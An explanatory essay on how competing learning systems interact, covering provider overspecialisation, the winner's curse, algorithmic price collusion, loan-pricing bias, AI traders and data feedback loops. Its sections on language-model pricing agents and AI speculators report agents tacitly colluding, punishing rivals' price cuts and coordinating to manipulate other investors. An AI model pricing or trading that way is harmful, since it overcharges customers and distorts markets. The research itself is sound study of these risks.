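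Training in this market settles down, unlike the car dealers' forecasts, which could swing ever more widely. Each provider's adjustments lower, on average, the total loss that customers experience with the providers they use. Customers who switch to a provider with a lower loss also reduce this total. Because both kinds of change lower the same total, the models can't cycle forever. The proof assumes that the adjustments shrink over time and that the models are linear with a convex loss.

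But the total leaves out each model's loss on the customers it never sees. Narang and colleagues proved that when τ is at least one half, a provider can have an arbitrarily large loss on the whole population, even though a model with a very small loss exists.

Their construction has two groups of people with the same spread of a single feature, x. With numbers filled in, suppose the outcome is 9x for 1% of people and −x for the other 99%. Provider A is the favourite of the small group and B of the large one. A's model multiplies x by a single number, which training moves to 9, while B's moves to −1. Scaling x to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 gives these average squared errors:

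| Model | Small group | Large group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model (9x) | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| B's model (−x) | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Best single model (−0.9x) | 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Nobody in this market gets a bad prediction, because everyone in the small group uses A, everyone in the large group uses B, and each model fits its own customers perfectly. The supposedly good single model would serve the small group terribly. The theorem shows a risk for a provider that wants new customers and for customers whose provider closes, but it doesn't show that current customers suffer.

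Loyal customers can suffer when shoppers outnumber them. Suppose the groups are equally large, the outcomes are 3x for people whose favourite is A and −x for those whose favourite is B, and only 30% of people follow their habit. The models can then settle at 0.2x for A and 1.8x for B, with each provider serving mainly shoppers whose favourite is the other one. A's loyal customers get an average squared error of 7.84, although B's model would give them 1.44. When fewer than half of people follow their habit, the models' starting points can affect where they settle, and Narang and colleagues have no general formula for the result.

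They therefore also ran simulations with τ at 0.3. In one, five models used census records to predict whether people in Alabama had a job. The worst model was right for about 47% of the whole population, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, while a model trained on everyone's data was right for 79%.

### Learning from rivals' models

The proposed remedy, which Narang and colleagues call probing, is for a provider to query its rivals' models. The provider draws descriptions of people from the whole population, asks one or more rivals for predictions, and treats these as real outcomes. If it queries several rivals, it uses the median prediction. It then trains on the predictions together with its own customers' data, and a weight, p, sets how much the predictions count.

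This works only if the borrowed labels are accurate. With squared error, enough queries and a suitable penalty on large parameters, the provider's loss on the whole population is at most

6B + (6 + 2/p)ε

Here B is the average squared error of the borrowed labels, and ε is the loss of the best possible model. B is small in any of these situations:

- The provider knows of a market leader whose model does well on the whole population, and queries only that model.
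- More than half of all the models are close to the best one, so the median is close too. The provider need not know which ones are good.
- The provider knows a group of rivals of which more than half are good, and queries that group.
- The provider knows each person's favourite provider and sends the query there. No rival has to be good overall, because each answers only for the kind of people it already serves.

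If five lenders forecast default rates of 7%, 8%, 9%, 30% and 50% for an applicant whose true risk is 8%, the median is 9%, which is close to the true risk despite the two bad forecasts. If three of the five are bad and the forecasts are 7%, 8%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the median is 30%. Training on borrowed labels still converges, because the convergence proof doesn't depend on the labels' quality. The provider ends up with a stable model that reproduces its rivals' error, and does so more closely when p is higher.

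Even accurate labels can make a learner's predictions worse for its own customers. If A queries B in the two-group example and gives the borrowed labels a weight of 1, A's error on the whole population falls from 99 to 0.99, but its error on its own customers rises from 0 to 98 because its simple model can't fit both groups. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest a smaller p for providers that care most about their existing customers.

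The gains were large in the simulations. Five models predicted employment from the census records, and another five predicted film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. In each group, one model used borrowed labels, and τ was 0.7.

| Whom the provider queried | Census accuracy, without and with queries | MovieLens squared error, without and with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's favourite provider | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
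| A known leader | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| All rivals, taking the median | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| For comparison: a model trained on everyone | 79% | about 3 |

About 50 queries were enough to reach 78% on the census data, which cover 38,221 people. In a third test, nine models classified Amazon reviews as positive or not, and each model was the favourite for one product category. Training without queries again left large gaps, and borrowed labels helped. On all three datasets, borrowed labels still helped when some queries went to a random rival instead of the right one.

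That was a fairly mild test of what happens when the conditions fail, since most queries still reached a competent model. The simulations also based people's favourite providers on recorded features or product categories, so a provider could work out whom to ask. A provider in the two-group example couldn't do this, because the groups look the same in the data.

The provider also queried its rivals only once, before training began. Narang and colleagues warn that continually querying rivals while all the models keep changing could be unstable, like repeated training on generated data.

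A rival's more accurate estimate would help the lender that underestimated Group B, but if both lenders had the same mistaken view of the group, neither could correct the other.

### When competition serves customers well

Einav and Rosenfeld reach a much more favourable result in *A Market for Accuracy* (2025). In their market, customers choose at random among the providers that predict correctly for them, and go without service if there are none. Providers take turns choosing the model that would win them the most customers, given their rivals' current models.

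With two providers, each one's market share is half the sum of its accuracy and the share of customers for whom it alone is right. Suppose both use the same model, which is right for 80% of customers. Each then has 40% of the market. If one switches to a model that is right for only 70%, including 15% whom its rival gets wrong, its share rises to 42.5% and its rival's rises to 52.5%. The share of customers who get a correct prediction from at least one provider rises from 80% to 95%.

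Einav and Rosenfeld simulated markets of two to six providers using two criminal-justice datasets and one on incomes. The models nearly stopped changing within two rounds, and the share of customers with a correct prediction was 17% to 64% higher than at the start. Einav and Rosenfeld also proved that if two providers choose from the same kinds of models, neither can have more than two-thirds of the market in equilibrium.

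Their providers specialise as well. In one three-provider market, the leader had 36% of customers even though its model was right for less than half of the population. This looks like the overspecialisation that Narang and colleagues describe, but this provider chose to specialise, knowing what it would give up.

The difference lies mainly in what providers and customers know. Einav and Rosenfeld assume that every provider trains on the same data about the whole population and knows how many rivals get each case right, so no provider lacks data on the customers it loses. In their model, customers can also find a provider that is right about them. The results show that competition among well-informed providers can settle quickly and benefit customers, but not that it corrects errors caused by missing data. Einav and Rosenfeld caution that equilibrium may not exist if providers have different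 data, and that real firms may keep their models private.

### The winner's curse

Borrowers and insurance customers have another reason not to choose the most accurate provider. They want a loan or a low price, which they are most likely to get from the provider that underestimates their risk the most. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from a 1971 paper on oil companies that overpaid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico.

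Smith (2019), in *Winner's Curse*, gives the example of a driver whose policy an insurer expects to cost €500. Suppose €500 is the true cost, and each insurer's estimate is equally likely to be €450, €500 or €550. Each insurer quotes its estimate, and the driver takes the lowest quote. With three insurers, at least one quotes €450 in 70% of cases, and the average winning quote is €467. The winner therefore loses €33 on average, even though the insurers' estimates are right on average. With five insurers, the average loss is €43. A group of actuaries, the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), used the same arithmetic for an auctioned painting and found that the winner's curse also worsens when the painting's value is more uncertain. In the insurance example, if the three insurers' estimates were equally likely to be €400, €450, €500, €550 or €600, the average loss would be €60.

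As with the lender's Groups A and B, an insurer can use its records to correct only underestimates of risk, because when it quotes too much, it loses the customer and never sees the claims.

Better estimates reduce the curse but don't remove it while any uncertainty remains, since the lowest quote still tends to come from the insurer with the largest underestimate. Insurers also have to add a margin to their quotes, because winning suggests that their estimate was too low. If all three add €33, the winner breaks even on average. With five insurers the margin has to be €43, so an insurer can start losing money when a rival enters, even if its model is as accurate as before.

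Automated bidders can make the same mistake. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested language models in sealed-bid auctions for items worth the same to every bidder. The winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

In lending, repeated applications also contribute to the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) models banks that make independent errors in judging applicants. Refused applicants try the next bank, which doesn't know about the refusal. If every bank correctly identifies 90% of bad borrowers, a bad borrower has a 10% chance of getting a loan from any one bank, but an 88% chance of getting one by applying to up to twenty.

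The table applies the model to 800 good and 200 bad borrowers.

| Banks and how they judge | Good borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers' share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, 90% accurate | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Two banks judging separately, each 90% accurate | 792 | 38 | 4.6% |
| Twenty banks judging separately, each 90% accurate | 800 | 176 | 18% |
| Twenty banks sharing one score, 90% accurate | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
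| Twenty banks sharing one score, 53% accurate | 426 | 94 | 18% |

A shared credit score that is barely better than a coin toss therefore leads to the same loss rate as twenty separate judgements that are each 90% accurate. But such a score is still not a good choice, because it denies loans to almost half of the good borrowers. Shaffer also shows that when most borrowers are good and bad ones usually repay, a shared score has to be almost as accurate as the separate judgements to be equally profitable. The model probably overstates the effect of having many banks, because real applicants give up after a few refusals and real banks' errors are not fully independent.

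### Fair lenders in an unfair market

A shared score protects lenders from one another's rejects, but a good borrower whom one lender wrongly refuses will be refused by the others too. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that this can make a market unfair even if every lender is fair.

Here a lender counts as fair if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, and the market counts as fair if the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants gets at least one offer. Suppose each of two lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. For the first group, the lenders use separate models with unrelated errors, so only 1% of creditworthy applicants get no offer. For the second group, both lenders lack data and buy the same model from a supplier. They refuse the same people, so 10% get no offer, and the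 market is unfair even though each lender is fair.

The shared model also makes its mistakes harder to discover. When the lenders' errors are unrelated, 90% of the creditworthy people whom one lender refuses can borrow from the other, and their repayments are evidence of the mistake. When both lenders use the same model, none of these people get a loan, so neither lender has repayment records showing that the refusals were wrong.

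Unequal access to lenders has a similar effect. Everyone in the first group might be able to apply to both lenders, while 60% of the second group can apply to only one. If each lender wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants, then 1% of the first group's creditworthy applicants and 6.4% of the second's get no offer, even when the lenders' errors are unrelated.

Making an individual lender fairer can even make the market less fair. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, a lender serves both groups but refuses some creditworthy applicants from the first group. A second lender serves only the first group and makes no mistakes, so those applicants still get loans. If a regulator requires the first lender to treat the groups equally, that lender may comply by refusing the same share of creditworthy applicants from the second group, who have no other lender.

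Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often such adjustments backfire, using about 890,000 LendingClub loans. The public data contain no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. When two lenders served the same applicants and trained on 100,000 loans each, adjusting both for fairness widened the gap between the two groups across the market in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the lenders' models or data differed. With 300 loans, the gap widened in more than three-quarters of runs.

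These figures show how often the gap widened, not by how much. In one run, it grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which is still small. When the second lender served only people with mortgages, the problem had disappeared by 100,000 loans. Better models therefore reduce the risk, but checking each lender separately would miss it.

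## Pricing algorithms that learn from markets their rivals also move

A seller can misjudge how even its existing customers respond to its prices. Its records show its own prices and sales, but those sales also depend on what its rivals charged. If the seller leaves rivals out of its demand model, it attributes part of the effect of their price changes to its own.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

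q = 100 − 2p + r

units a day, where p is its own price in dollars and r is its rival's. A seller loses two sales when it raises its price by $1 and gains one when its rival does so. Neither seller knows this formula. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, then charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right.

Suppose a seller tries prices of $30 and $40. If its rival's price varies independently and averages $35 in both cases, the seller sells an average of 75 units at $30 and 55 at $40. It correctly estimates that each extra dollar loses it two sales. If the rival always charges the same price as the seller, the seller sells 70 units at $30 and 60 at $40. It then estimates that each extra dollar loses it only one sale, because it doesn't know that its rival's increase sent it some customers.

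With the correct slope of 2, a seller's best price is (100 + r)/4, where r is its rival's price. Both prices settle at $33.33, the competitive equilibrium, where neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. With a slope of 1, the fitted line is q = 100 − p and the best price is $50, the price a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge.

Cases in between are possible too. In the seller's records, let k be the average change in the rival's price for each dollar increase in the seller's own price. The estimated slope is then 2 − k. If k is the same for both sellers and stays constant, their prices settle at 100/(3 − k).

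| k | Estimated sales lost per extra dollar | Final price | Daily profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | $25 | $1,875 |
| 0 | 2 | $33.33 | $2,222 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | $40 | $2,400 |
| 1 | 1 | $50 | $2,500 |

At $50, each seller is making a mistake, because it could earn $2,812.50 a day by cutting its price to $37.50 if its rival stayed at $50. Its records don't show this, since the line predicts 50 sales at $50 and the seller makes 50 sales. To discover the error, the seller would have to change its price while its rival's stayed the same. It also has little reason to look for errors, because both sellers earn more than they would in the competitive equilibrium.

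*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines whether such models account for competition automatically because their data come from a competitive market, as some revenue managers had assumed. In repeated pricing games between two sellers, prices could converge to the competitive equilibrium, the joint-monopoly price, or many other levels that depended on where the sellers started. The outcome depended on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand.

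### When an airline competes with its own cheap seats

The missing influence can also be the company's own action. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare passengers. Some people who would pay the full fare buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. The airline mistakes the lost full-fare sales for weak demand, holds back fewer seats on the next flight, and sells even more cheap tickets to people who would have paid more.

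Suppose a 100-seat flight attracts 60 people who would pay $500 if they had to and 90 who would pay only $100. Everyone tries for a cheap seat first, so 40% of the cheap seats go to people who would have paid $500. If the airline holds back 60 seats to sell at $500, 16 of the 60 people willing to pay that get one of the 40 cheap seats, and the other 44 pay full fare. If it then holds back only as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous flight, full-fare sales fall to about 38, then 35, and eventually about 33. Revenue per flight falls from $26,000 to about $23,300.

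The loop gain here is only 0.4, so the decline stops. But the airline repeats the misjudgement on every flight, which keeps its estimate far below the 60 people who would pay full fare. Unlike the two sellers, the airline loses money from its mistake, so it has a reason to find the error.

### How separate algorithms start moving together

The two sellers reach $50 only if their prices move together, and it isn't obvious why independent sellers' prices would. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that sellers' algorithms can make prices move together without any communication.

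They studied "upper confidence bound" algorithms, which give each possible price a score:

average past profit + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices with few trials. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score, and it ignores rivals.

Hansen and colleagues proved that when two such sellers choose between a high and a low price, and demand has no random variation, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero. In their model, each seller earns more at the low price whatever its rival does, but both earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. Each algorithm begins by trying both prices once. After those two rounds, the sellers have identical records, even if they tried the prices in opposite orders, so they make the same choice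 in every later round. Neither ever again sees what happens when it alone cuts its price. Each seller's records come increasingly from rounds in which both charged the same price, and in those rounds the high price earns more.

Random variation in demand can break this pattern. If demand at the low price happens to be high for one seller but not the other, their records differ and they start experimenting at different times. Each can then learn that undercutting the other is profitable. Hansen and colleagues tested this in simulations with 91 possible prices from 10 cents to $1, where the competitive price was 40 cents and the joint-monopoly price was 80 cents. They ran each market 500 times for 2 million periods. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table compares the size of profits with their random variation.

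| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the two prices ended within a cent of each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.47 | 3% |
| 0.4 | $0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | $0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | $0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | $0.75 | 69% |

Noise protects customers here, although it usually makes learning harder. Random experiments protect them too. When both sellers used an algorithm that chose a price at random in 1% of periods and otherwise charged the price with the best record, the median price was 41 or 42 cents at every noise level.

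Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in price records for 830 best-selling Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. For many products, the top two sellers' prices either moved almost perfectly together or hardly moved together at all. Among the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices were more closely linked and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations, but the data don't cover the sellers' algorithms or costs. Sellers with the same supplier, for example, would also tend to raise prices together.

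Sellers' price experiments can coincide even when their algorithms differ. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, list several practical reasons. Amazon limits how often software can request data and change prices, so many repricers work in batches at regular times. One software supplier may update many clients' prices on the same schedule, and some repricers reset prices at night. Events such as Black Friday also move many prices at once.

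Light and Wang proved that, under certain conditions on demand, sellers' prices converge to a level that depends on which rivals' prices each seller observes and how strongly its own price experiments are correlated with those of the rivals it doesn't observe. If sellers see every rival's price, or if the unseen rivals experiment independently, prices converge to the competitive equilibrium. If sellers see no rival's price and their experiments are positively correlated, prices can end up above that equilibrium. If they see only some rivals' prices, prices can end up below it, for instance when small sellers observe one major seller but not each other.

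### Starting prices can be enough

Prices can rise above competitive levels even when sellers' price experiments are not correlated. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers whose prices vary independently during an initial period. Each seller then repeatedly fits a line to its own records and charges the best price according to that line.

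In the two-seller example, suppose both sellers start at around $20, with tiny independent variations. Each correctly estimates a slope of 2 and raises its price to (100 + 20)/4 = $30. Each now has records of about 80 sales at $20 and 70 sales at $30. These points lie on the line q = 100 − p, so both sellers conclude that $50 is the best price. Their prices rose together only because both had started too low, but each seller mistook the effect of the joint increase for its customers' response to its own price.

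Baek and colleagues proved a general version of this for sellers with similar products and straight-line demand. If both starting prices are the same and the initial variation is very small, a long run of updates leads to one of two results:

- Sellers that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end up at the monopoly price.
- Sellers that start between those two prices stay where they started.

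When both sellers start at $40, they begin to cut towards $35, which makes their records correlated and lowers the estimated slope. Once the estimate reaches 1.5, $40 looks like the best price again and the sellers stop adjusting, so the intermediate prices persist.

As Baek and colleagues point out, Cooper and colleagues' 2015 paper showed which prices could last, by constructing a short history that would freeze sellers at each one, but not which prices sellers would reach from an ordinary start. The new theorem answers that question by guaranteeing high prices whenever the starting prices are similar enough and on the same side of the competitive price. If starting prices cluster in a randomly placed band, the chance of high prices is at least one in four for any number of sellers. Near the boundary, the outcome depends on chance. In one set of 2,500 simulated markets that started just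 below the competitive price, about a quarter stayed near it and the rest moved close to the monopoly price.

Baek and colleagues then simulated the Boston rental market, using census data on 801 representative homes and 920 households. They treated each home as a separate firm and assumed that actual rents were competitive, which implied that joint monopoly rents would be roughly 25% higher. After 50 periods of varied starting rents and 450 updates, the median rent was above the competitive level for most starting points. Rents stayed closest to that level when they started there. Because the simulation assumes that current rents are competitive, it doesn't show that Boston landlords overcharge.

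More initial variation brought prices closer to the competitive level, because it gave each seller more evidence from price changes that its rivals didn't share. Light and Wang's sellers, who keep experimenting, reach the competitive level if their experiments are independent. A seller that experiments only at launch is therefore at greater risk of missing the competitive price than one that keeps experimenting.

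### High prices that rest on punishment

An economist would hesitate to call any of this collusion. As usually defined, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. The sellers who mistakenly charge $50 have no such scheme, and either could gain by undercutting the other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that algorithms can learn the real thing. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every price the seller might charge in every situation. The situation here is the set of prices that all the sellers charged recently. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

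new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profits count. The last term makes punishment possible. If rivals respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, the algorithm reaches a situation with lower values, which lowers the value of the original cut.

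Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of their experiment. The algorithms typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. When one seller undercut, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four.

In the two-seller example, a brief punishment can be enough to make a price cut unprofitable. A seller that cuts its price from $50 to $37.50 gains $312.50 on the first day. If its rival then drops to $33.33 for two days and the seller has to follow, the seller loses about $278 on each of those days, and the two losses together exceed the gain.

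A price of $50 can therefore come from either a mistake or a threat, and looking at average prices doesn't show which. One test would be to make one seller cut its price for a while and watch how the other responds. A seller that ignores rivals has no reason to retaliate, but its sales would fall, and it might slowly lower its price as it updates its estimates. A colluding seller would respond directly to the cut and later return to the high price.

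The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Light and Wang's result implies that showing sellers one another's prices would correct their mistaken demand estimates. But sellers could also use those prices to see who undercut them, which they need to know to punish that rival.

When all the sellers share an error that produces "collusion by mistake", their profits are higher than in the competitive equilibrium, so a firm that checks its accounts would find the algorithm a success. This weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that such collusion is less worrying because a firm would soon drop an algorithm that fails badly at maximising profit.

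### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations used a pricing algorithm, so they inferred this from the stations' behaviour. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, the team looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of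 them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore relied on differences in how widely each brand's stations had adopted it, on the assumption that headquarters often encourages or subsidises adoption. They found that:

- Adoption raised a station's margin (the difference between its price and its costs) by about 15%.
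- Stations without local competitors saw no such increase.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

Local monopolists did not gain, as they should have if the software had merely helped stations understand their customers, which suggests that competition weakened. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this behavior to punishment, but stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company.

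The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported increases of 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations shared a supplier that might have coordinated their prices. A demand model that leaves out rivals is a less likely explanation here, because suppliers advertise that their software uses competitors' prices.

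### Language models as pricing agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into a market like Calvano and colleagues'. They told each agent in ordinary language to maximise its firm's long-term profit, and after every period they showed it all the prices and its own sales. They didn't give it the demand formula, suggest that it cooperate, or mention that its competitor was a computer program, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

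Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. When the opening paragraph of their instructions ended by repeating that the agent should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When it ended by mentioning that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The results held with unequal firms, with different algorithms facing each other and, in a version from August 2026, with the newer model GPT-5.2.

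To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier point, replaced an agent's written reasoning with text from another session about avoiding a price war, and let the session continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low prices with low prices of their own for several periods, less strongly each time. This pattern looks much more like punishment than a mistaken demand estimate.

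*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier studies suggesting that language models can restrict competition in other ways. In one study, firms run by language models that sold several goods and remembered past rounds divided the markets among themselves without communicating. In another, a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

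### How far these results apply to real markets

The most common objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning, and a shop that changed its price every hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000. Hansen and colleagues' 2 million periods would take 57 years at one every 15 minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that their algorithms start raising prices much earlier. A better answer is that other methods learn faster. Language models need no training on the market before they start, and in Baek and colleagues' rental simulations, rents were already above the competitive level after five updates.

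The results also depend on details of the algorithm. Baek and colleagues note that Q-learning produces lasting collusion only with carefully chosen settings for its memory, exploration and the weight it gives to future profits. They also cite proofs that another family of learning algorithms converges to the competitive equilibrium. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, changing the algorithm moved prices from near-monopoly to competitive levels. The concern remains, but these findings rule out any general forecast that automated pricing raises prices.

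Most of the simulated markets are simple, with a few similar firms and constant demand. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion persisted with unequal costs and random demand, and Baek and colleagues' rental model includes many different homes and customers. But customers in these models don't stockpile, wait for sales or learn about products. The German study covers a real market, but its researchers did not observe the algorithms.

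It's also unclear how many sellers ignore their rivals. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate, now about a decade old, that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling Amazon products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. Many retailers now track competitors, but they may track the wrong ones. Light and Wang point out that an Amazon seller also competes with other websites and local shops, whose prices are harder to follow.

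Some researchers argue that algorithms can strengthen competition. Fisher (2025) summarises models in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand. He also describes evidence that landlords' software makes rents respond faster to market conditions and therefore fall further in downturns. But rents could still be higher on average, so this evidence doesn't settle whether tenants gain overall.

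### Selection bias in loan prices

A bank that sets individual interest rates wants to know how likely each applicant is to accept a given rate. Its records show only each applicant's response to the one rate it offered them, and it didn't choose that rate at random.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants compare offers from many banks and half don't. Of those who compare, 50% would accept a rate of 4% and 20% would accept 5%. Of the others, 90% would accept 4% and 80% would accept 5%. The bank's clerks offer 4% to the applicants who compare, because they mention competing offers, and 5% to everyone else. In the bank's records, 50% of applicants offered 4% accepted, and 80% of those offered 5% did. A model trained on these records would predict that raising the rate attracts more borrowers. If the clerks had assigned the rates at random, acceptance would have been 70% at 4% and 50% at 5%.

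In *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing*, Bockel-Rickermann, Verboven and colleagues (2023) call this bid selection bias and attribute it to the bank's existing pricing rules, clerks' prejudices, and customers' choices about which loans to apply for. They tested seven methods on partly simulated data about Belgian mortgage applications, varying the strength of the bias. Standard methods such as logistic regression and ordinary neural networks did badly when the bias was strong, while newer methods designed to estimate cause and effect could overcome it.

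These methods need two conditions that tend to conflict in practice. Similar customers must have received different rates, or the bank has nothing to compare. The bank must also have recorded everything that influenced both the rate and the customer's decision. Clerks' discounts can provide the variation, but the second condition fails if clerks base them on unrecorded conversations. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues assumed that both conditions held and that the bank knew about competing offers, which real banks often don't. They consider randomised price trials infeasible in lending because of regulation, ethics and cost.

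A bank that lacks information about its competitors makes the same error as the two sellers. When funding costs rise, most banks raise their rates at about the same time, so customers have nowhere cheaper to go. If the bank learns from those periods without knowing its competitors' rates, it will underestimate how many customers would leave if it raised its rate alone.

### AI traders

Financial traders face a similar problem, because their own orders and their competitors' orders move the price they learn from. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this problem and, according to a summary by Fish and colleagues, found that speculators that use Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level.

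Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that biased learning, as well as threats, can sustain such profits. A trader who loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders, and then never finds out that they are usually profitable. Like a lender that learns nothing about the applicants it refuses, the trader corrects only overestimates of profit and becomes too cautious.

An invented example shows why caution can be profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1. In the competitive equilibrium, each buys about 3,300 shares and earns about $11,100. If both have learned from bad luck to stop at 2,500, each earns $12,500. The price also rises by only $5 instead of $6.67, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth.

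However, both traders profit from the bias only if they share it. If only one stops at 2,500 shares, the other earns the most by buying 3,750. The first then earns about $9,400 and the second about $14,100. Traders that use the same algorithm are more likely to develop the same bias, and so to profit from it.

More recent research by Dou and Goldstein concerns investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because prices are falling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. For example, the speculators might buy enough to start a rise, wait for these investors to push the price higher, and sell to them near the top. The speculators profit when other investors amplify a price error, so they have a reason to start the feedback loop rather than correct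 the error.

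## Training on other models' outputs: how much outside data is enough

A pricing algorithm learns from sales or profits that its rivals have influenced. A model learns from other models more directly when it trains on labels or text they produced. Suppose home insurers use software to tag each claim with its cause, such as a burst pipe or a slow leak, and put the tagged claims in a shared database. An insurer that retrains its tagger on the database is using its own past tags, its competitors' tags and some tags that staff chose by hand. If one tagger mistakes slow leaks for burst pipes, every insurer's next model can learn the mistake. Unlike an error in a message between agents, this mistake spreads through retraining.

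The staff's tags are the outside data in this loop, so the insurers need to know how many of them to keep paying for.

### A limit on the bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) derived a limit on how far such a loop can move a model away from human labels. In each round, the dataset keeps all its old examples and gains m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model. They follow one statistic, such as the share of claims tagged as burst pipes, and define the model's bias as the difference between the statistic's value in the model's outputs and its value in the human labels.

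Let δ be the most by which a model's outputs can differ, on average, from its own training data on this statistic. If the training data have a bias of b, the model's outputs have a bias of at most b + δ. Those outputs make up k/(m + k) of the new data, and the rest has no bias. In the worst case, the bias in the data therefore stops growing when

b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ)

This gives b = (k/m)δ. Adding the model's own error, δ, gives the limit on its total bias:

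total bias ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, the limit is 5δ. If staff tag 60% of claims as burst pipes and δ is one percentage point, the tagger can't tag more than 65% that way. The 5δ limit matches the earlier formula for a standing bias, with a loop gain of 0.8.

The multiplier is 1 divided by the human share of new data, so it is 2 at a share of 50%, 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%. If δ is one point and an insurer can tolerate a bias of three points, its staff need to tag at least a third of new claims.

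The bias approaches its limit very slowly because the old records stay in the database. If the database starts with 20,000 staff-tagged claims, the bias is at most 1.9δ after 12 rounds and 2.9δ after 100, by the same calculation. An insurer that measured the bias after a year of monthly updates could easily underestimate its eventual size.

Taori and Hashimoto analysed a single model, but the argument also covers several insurers that train on the whole database, as long as each tagger's error stays within δ. It also requires the human labels to be independent of the taggers. If staff accept the tagger's suggestion without checking it for half of their 1,000 claims, m falls to 500, k rises to 4,500 and the limit doubles to 10δ. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) cites evidence that AI output appears even in labels that crowd workers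 supply as human work.

### Models that exaggerate their training data

The limit assumes that the training method is "uniformly faithful", meaning that for any training labels, the statistic in the trained model's outputs stays within δ of the statistic in those labels. The error δ must also not increase as the dataset grows.

A model can be as accurate as possible and still fail this condition. Suppose many claims are described only as "water damage in kitchen", and two-thirds of them come from burst pipes. A tagger that always picks the likeliest cause tags them all as burst pipes. It is right 67% of the time, the best possible rate, but its δ is 33 points. Five times that is more than 100 points, so the limit is useless. With 1,000 staff tags and 4,000 model tags per round, 93% of the new records for these claims would be tagged "burst pipe". A tagger that assigned "burst pipe" to a random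 two-thirds of the claims would keep the correct proportions but be right only 56% of the time.

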